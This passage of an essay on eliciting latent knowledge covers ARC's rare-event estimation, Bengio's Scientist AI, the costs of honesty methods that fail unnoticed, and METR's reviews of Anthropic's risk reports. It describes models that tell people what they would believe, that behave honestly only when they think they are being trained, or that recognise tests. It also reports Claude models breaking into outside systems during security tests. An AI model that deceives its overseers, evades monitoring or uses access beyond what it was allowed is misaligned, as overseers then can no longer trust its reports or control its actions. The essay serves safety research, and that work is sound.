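and its second layer outputs max(a − b, 0). We can estimate the average output without running the network:

1. Before negative values become zero, both sums in the first layer follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5.
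2. A standard formula then gives a and b a mean of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, and a variance of about 8.5.
3. In this network a and b are independent, so a − b has mean 0, variance of about 17 and standard deviation of about 4.13.
4. If a − b also followed a bell curve, the average output would be 4.13/√(2π), or about 1.65.

The true average is about 1.41. The estimate is too high because a and b are both zero a quarter of the time, so a − b doesn't follow a bell curve. An estimate from running the network on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.26, slightly more than this one. We can improve the estimate by tracking more cumulants. Adding the fourth, which reflects how common extreme values are, lowers it to about 1.56.

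In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of numbers, so the sums are usually much closer to bell curves and the method works better. Wu and colleagues tested networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide. Their method beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, over a range of computing budgets in which the largest was about ten million times the smallest. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough accuracy, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers only some kinds of network, and the method gets worse as layers are added.

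The method's advantage also grows as the event it estimates becomes rarer. This is useful for safety because a thousand tests will almost certainly miss something disastrous that a model does once in a billion inputs, while the vault's search for plans could still find it. The Alignment Research Center has since started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve on these algorithms.

This work is still a long way from eliciting knowledge. The networks have random weights, so they haven't learned anything a reporter could report. Training gives a network structure, and an estimate that ignores it may be badly wrong. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of how to find and use such structure. ARC has also spent very little time on real data, as opposed to inputs drawn from a bell curve.

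ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Even with a perfect method of estimation, ARC would have to define a good outcome in a way that distinguishes making the world good from making people think it is good. This is again the difference between the translator and the simulator, and it belongs to what the same account calls the most neglected part of the agenda.

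### ARC's odds in 2026

Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026 and explained its aims in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to explain how a powerful network behaves in training, use the explanations to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to train it better. For example, if ARC understood why a model's answers were accurate in training, it might discover that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained.

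The plan depends on two bets. One is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. Nobody can yet explain neural networks in the same way. We can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of math problem, for example, but we can't predict the rate by analyzing how the model works.

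He is less confident that an explanation is nearly as easy to find as the behavior it explains. People have found and explained mathematical patterns by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent, which finds complicated behavior in networks, could find the explanations too. He puts the chance of this below 50%.

Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. His 2021 estimate of 50% was for whether a solution to ELK existed. The two aren't directly comparable, since a solution could exist but be found too late.

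The 10% matters for the charge of waste because anyone who wants honesty researchers to drop behavioral methods and join ARC is recommending a project that its own director thinks will probably miss its main goals. Christiano does not recommend that everyone join. He describes ARC's approach as the most promising single backup in case existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of that at 20–30%. By "break down" he means nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. In the other 70–80% of cases, the methods could work in principle, but developers might still apply them too carelessly to prevent a takeover.

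He also thinks that if ARC's bet fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The chance of finding out early makes the bet a better use of a few researchers' time than the 10% alone suggests.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, hopes to avoid the problem by building a model that is honest by design. His nonprofit, LawZero, calls the design Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that language models first learn to predict the next words of a text, while this model learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, using data that separates facts from people's claims.

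Most of the training data are claims, so few statements are marked as fact. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the model to consider, for every claim, the possibility that someone made it because it is true. This trains the model to judge what is true, even on subjects where the data contain only claims.

The model can also propose other statements that would help answer a question, such as "something is covering the camera lens". It estimates how likely each one is and uses the estimates in its answer. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support the answer should lower the model's training score. The training never rewards the model for the effects of its answers, so persuading people doesn't raise its score.

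In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a model may withhold what it knows but won't lie, and that people can trust it when it is confident. This would be enough for many purposes. For example, people using an AI to protect a diamond in a vault could keep the diamond safe by rejecting every plan the AI was uncertain about, though they would reject some good plans too.

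Bengio and colleagues support the design with a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous model:

chance of a dangerous model ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous models among models with the same training score, whatever that score is. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If at most one model in a million were dangerous at any score, and training could make dangerous models at most 100 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones.

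Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes, which a model is very unlikely to make by accident. The human simulator is a difficult case for this argument because it follows one fairly simple rule, to say what people would believe, which makes it wrong about every plan that fools people. Bengio and colleagues could answer that such a model would explain its data less well than one that tracked the facts, but this answer depends on their untested assumption that the model would take factual statements literally.

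The design also lacks an algorithm for the process that separates facts from claims, specifying only what that process must achieve.

The design appeals partly because the model is not an agent and has no goals. The 2026 impossibility theorem could still apply, since Friedl and colleagues write that their results also cover systems that aren't agents, and name Scientist AI as an example. A better reason to think the theorem may not apply is that the training has no evaluator for the model to simulate. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

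But the model could still interpret a factual statement as meaning only that well-informed people would believe it. In ARC's game, the breaker could win by describing a plausible case in which this happens. So Scientist AI is not yet a worst-case solution, and like the behavioral methods, it depends on how real models generalize.

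## Whether methods that may fail later are worth developing now

Developers who want honest AI have to choose among methods that may stop working, and even Christiano thinks ARC probably won't find something better in time. A method that eventually fails can still do good before then. How much good it does depends on what people achieve with it while it works and whether they notice when it stops working.

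### What a temporary method can achieve

Suppose an honesty method works on models up to the level of a good alignment researcher but not beyond. Developers could ask a model at that level to look for a better method and to point out the flaws in its own proposals. Once they had the better method, the old one's failure on stronger systems would no longer matter. This is roughly the handover that Leike hopes for. A method that fails just above the level at which AI becomes useful for alignment research is therefore worth far more than one that fails just below it.

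ARC fears that methods that rely on human judges may stop working soon after AI reaches human level. Christiano prefers methods that have no particular reason to stop working just as failure becomes catastrophic. For example, if a method requires people to understand a model's internals in a certain way, they can test whether they can do that while models are still harmless.

Researchers can also learn from a method's failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the other one, from January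 2026, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic learned a good deal from this, although it took seven months to find the January case and might have taken longer without an outside evaluator. But anyone who read these transcripts would have recognized a break-in, whereas a human simulator's false answers look fine to readers, so a search of this kind would miss them. To study such failures, researchers have to produce them on purpose, as they do when a weak model stands in for the human judge. Christiano gives a better than even chance that, if deception turns out to be a real problem, researchers can first produce and study it in the laboratory.

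Weak methods may also be more useful together. Christiano and colleagues' rule is to heed any reporter that signals tampering, so a single honest reporter is enough, whereas the simulators could outvote it in a majority vote. If each reporter independently has a 20% chance of turning out to be a direct translator, the chance of having at least one is 67% with five reporters and 89% with ten. Training extra reporters also adds fairly little compute if each one needs little compared with the predictor.

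This makes even a method that usually fails worth having, if it fails for different reasons from the others. Christiano says he would be scared to rely on large amounts of riskier training data, but he is willing to use it for some reporters if others learn from safer data, because the two kinds seem to go wrong in different ways.

The 89% depends on the reporters being independent. If there is a 50% chance that something they share, such as labels with predictable mistakes, turns all of them into simulators, then no number of reporters can raise the chance of an honest one above 50%. False alarms also add up. If each reporter wrongly flags 2% of safe plans, at least one of ten independent reporters will flag about 18% of them. The owner of a diamond might accept that, but a company selling an AI product probably wouldn't. Christiano also requires that developers not select reporters for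 how alarming their answers are. Developers who did so would presumably end up with reporters that flag tampering everywhere.

### How a method can do harm

People who trust a method that has stopped working may be worse off than if they had never had it. For example, a company might release a system because it scored well on honesty, when without the score it would have waited.

Companies sometimes reach reassuring conclusions on weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed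 that the risk was very low because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

This harmed nobody, since the conclusion seems to have been right. The danger is that the same evidence would have looked just as reassuring if the conclusion had been wrong. Honesty research can contribute to such arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely, and one of its supporting claims relies on the company's own alignment assessment.

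Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the chemical and biological weapons coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. People could have found that failure by looking in the right place, but it is harder to see how they would recognize a failure of honesty on questions they can't check.

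Another drawback is that researchers tend to work on what they can measure. A team can score a model on questions with known answers in a day, but it can't score answers to questions that nobody can answer. If researchers neglect those harder questions, they can report steady progress without getting any closer to solving ELK. Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has happened. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even that check would not have shown how much of the safety work concerned questions that nobody can answer.

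The sudden breakdown that ARC fears would make false assurance more dangerous, because people would have little time to withdraw a system they had trusted. Anthropic lists among its limitations the possibility that a model's capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as it gets larger. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would make good results less informative than they look.

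### An illustrative sum

Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on how likely each outcome is. The table below compares a world with behavioral honesty research to one without it. "Effect" is the change in the probability that advanced AI turns out well. All the numbers are invented.

| What happens to the methods | Effect | Hopeful probability | Contribution | Pessimistic probability | Contribution |
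|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They keep working | +0.05 | 0.30 | +0.0150 | 0.05 | +0.0025 |
| They work long enough to hand over to something better | +0.03 | 0.30 | +0.0090 | 0.10 | +0.0030 |
| They fail and nobody notices | −0.02 | 0.40 | −0.0080 | 0.85 | −0.0170 |
| Total | | 1.00 | +0.0160 | 1.00 | −0.0115 |

The hopeful person thinks there is a 70% chance that the methods will not last, which includes the chance of a handover, because the methods eventually fail in that case too. On these estimates, the research is still worth doing. If lasting success and a handover are equally likely, the total stays positive until the chance of unnoticed failure reaches two thirds. A critic therefore has to show more than that the methods will probably fail.

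On the pessimist's estimates, the research is worse than wasted only because they include −0.02 for harm from false assurance. Without that harm, the total would be +0.0055. The size of the harm depends on what companies would do without a misleadingly good honesty score. If they would release the system anyway, as the frequent lying of released models on the MASK benchmark suggests they might, the score changes little. If they would have held it back, −0.02 may understate the harm.

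The table also leaves out failures that people notice. Suppose half of the pessimist's 0.85 consists of such failures, and each is worth +0.01 because researchers learn from it. The pessimistic total then rises from −0.0115 to +0.00125. Research that makes failures easier to notice could therefore be worthwhile even if it prevented none of them.

Effects of this size make sense only if the outcome was uncertain to begin with. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* mentions a Yudkowsky character who thinks a careless project is so unlikely to succeed that helping with small improvements isn't worth her time. Shlegeris uses a logistic curve for the chance of success. On that curve, an improvement that raises a 50% chance to 55% would raise a 1% chance to only about 1.2%, and a breakthrough that raises a 50% chance to 95% would raise a 1% chance to about 16%.

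At 50%, the small improvement is worth as much as a one in nine chance of the breakthrough, but at 1% it is worth only as much as a one in 70 chance. People close to despair therefore have good reason to prefer long shots like ARC's, even at odds that would put off anyone more hopeful. So two people can disagree about behavioral research even if they agree completely about how well the methods work.

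Research can also be a waste if the same people could have done something better. Suppose that by working on theory they would have raised ARC's chance of success from 10% to 12%, and that success would add 0.20 to the chance of a good outcome. Giving up that work subtracts 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 from each total, so the hopeful total falls to +0.012 and the pessimistic one to −0.0155. The move to theory would have to raise ARC's chance from 10% to 18% to bring the hopeful total down to zero.

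That seems a lot to expect from moving people whose skills are mostly in running experiments. But these totals are for a whole field, and the first few people to move would probably help ARC more than the last few. A mathematician who now trains models for honesty might well do more good at ARC, even if the field as a whole is right to carry on.

The two kinds of work can also complement each other. Christiano expects ARC's approach to help people elicit knowledge in practice even if the worst-case problem has no solution, because it suggests algorithms to try and difficulties to watch for. He describes these as one input to a much messier process that relies on experiments, so theory would be less useful if everyone running experiments switched to theory.

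### How much warning, and how much time

The most relevant evidence about unnoticed failure comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October in response to Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

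This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the risk report. It suggests that the evidence might have looked much the same if Anthropic's alignment training had failed, which makes the bottom row of the table somewhat more likely, but it doesn't show that the training did fail. Limited capability also stops being a reason to expect low risk once models improve enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had cited it a year earlier among its reasons for agreeing that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Models have become much more capable since then, and Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" between its February and August reports.

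How long the reason holds depends on how fast AI improves. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (between 1.5 and 2.8 times, at 95% confidence). Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than it looked. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI.

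Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the 1.9 figure is right, a method that would have lasted three years at the old pace will last about 19 months. AI may not speed up honesty research equally to make up for this, because METR's estimate covers tasks with clear criteria for success, and finding out what a model knows about things nobody can check has no clear criteria. There is a real chance that models will improve faster than the methods for keeping them honest.

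The acceleration also surprised people whose job is to track it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone who plans to replace a behavioral method before it breaks has to make a similar forecast, and underestimating the speedup leaves them less time than planned.

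Warnings can be hard to read even when a company has decided in advance what will count as one. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which the company called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

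METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

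For months it was unclear whether a measurable quantity had passed a preset threshold. A gradual decline in honesty on questions people can't check has no agreed measure, so a warning of it would probably be even less clear. But the process ended with a public warning, which an outside evaluator with access to internal data helped produce. Developers could set similar thresholds for honesty on questions people can still check, though these would not cover the human simulator.

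Short timelines are a problem for theory too. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. ARC might need that long just to find out that its approach doesn't work. A pause would give ARC more time and keep behavioral methods in use on the kinds of systems where they work best. Without a pause, developers can at least use behavioral methods on the next model.

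### Questions people can no longer judge

If AI systems already answer questions that people can't judge, some honesty methods may be failing unnoticed now. In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond what people can do unaided, but its answers can still be checked. Many of the proofs that AI systems found in 2026 came in a form that a program called a proof checker can verify step by step, however surprising the result.

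These proofs could supply the training labels that ARC's builder was looking for. Suppose nearly all mathematicians expect a certain conjecture to be true, but a model has worked out that it is false. A human simulator, which can learn from mathematicians' papers what they expect, answers "true". The direct translator answers "false", and a checked proof confirms this. The judges are wrong, and the model both knows the answer and can predict their mistake, a combination that has been hard to arrange in honesty experiments. If 50 of 1,000 training questions were like this, the translator would get all 1,000 right and the simulator 950.

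ARC's breaker could reply that a bad reporter might say what a proof checker would accept wherever a proof is possible, and what people would believe everywhere else. It would also score 1,000. This rule is more complicated than the plain human simulator, so training might be less likely to find it, but the labels can't rule it out. Mathematics is also unusually free of ontology mismatch, because its concepts have exact definitions. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended to ask, but that is much easier than working out which part of a predictor stands for a diamond.

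No proof checker can verify the answers to most questions about the world. For example, METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Developers will have the fewest reliable labels for the questions where they most need truthful answers. As AI does more of the research, they will want to ask models questions like this one, including whether a new training method has made the models' successors less honest.

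Sometimes people can check any one of a model's answers but not all of them, as when Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for signs of break-ins. If Claude had wrongly cleared nine transcripts, a person who reread 1,000 at random would have had about a one in 1,000 chance of finding any of them. Behavioral methods can still help, because developers can plant familiar kinds of break-ins among the transcripts and see how many Claude reports.
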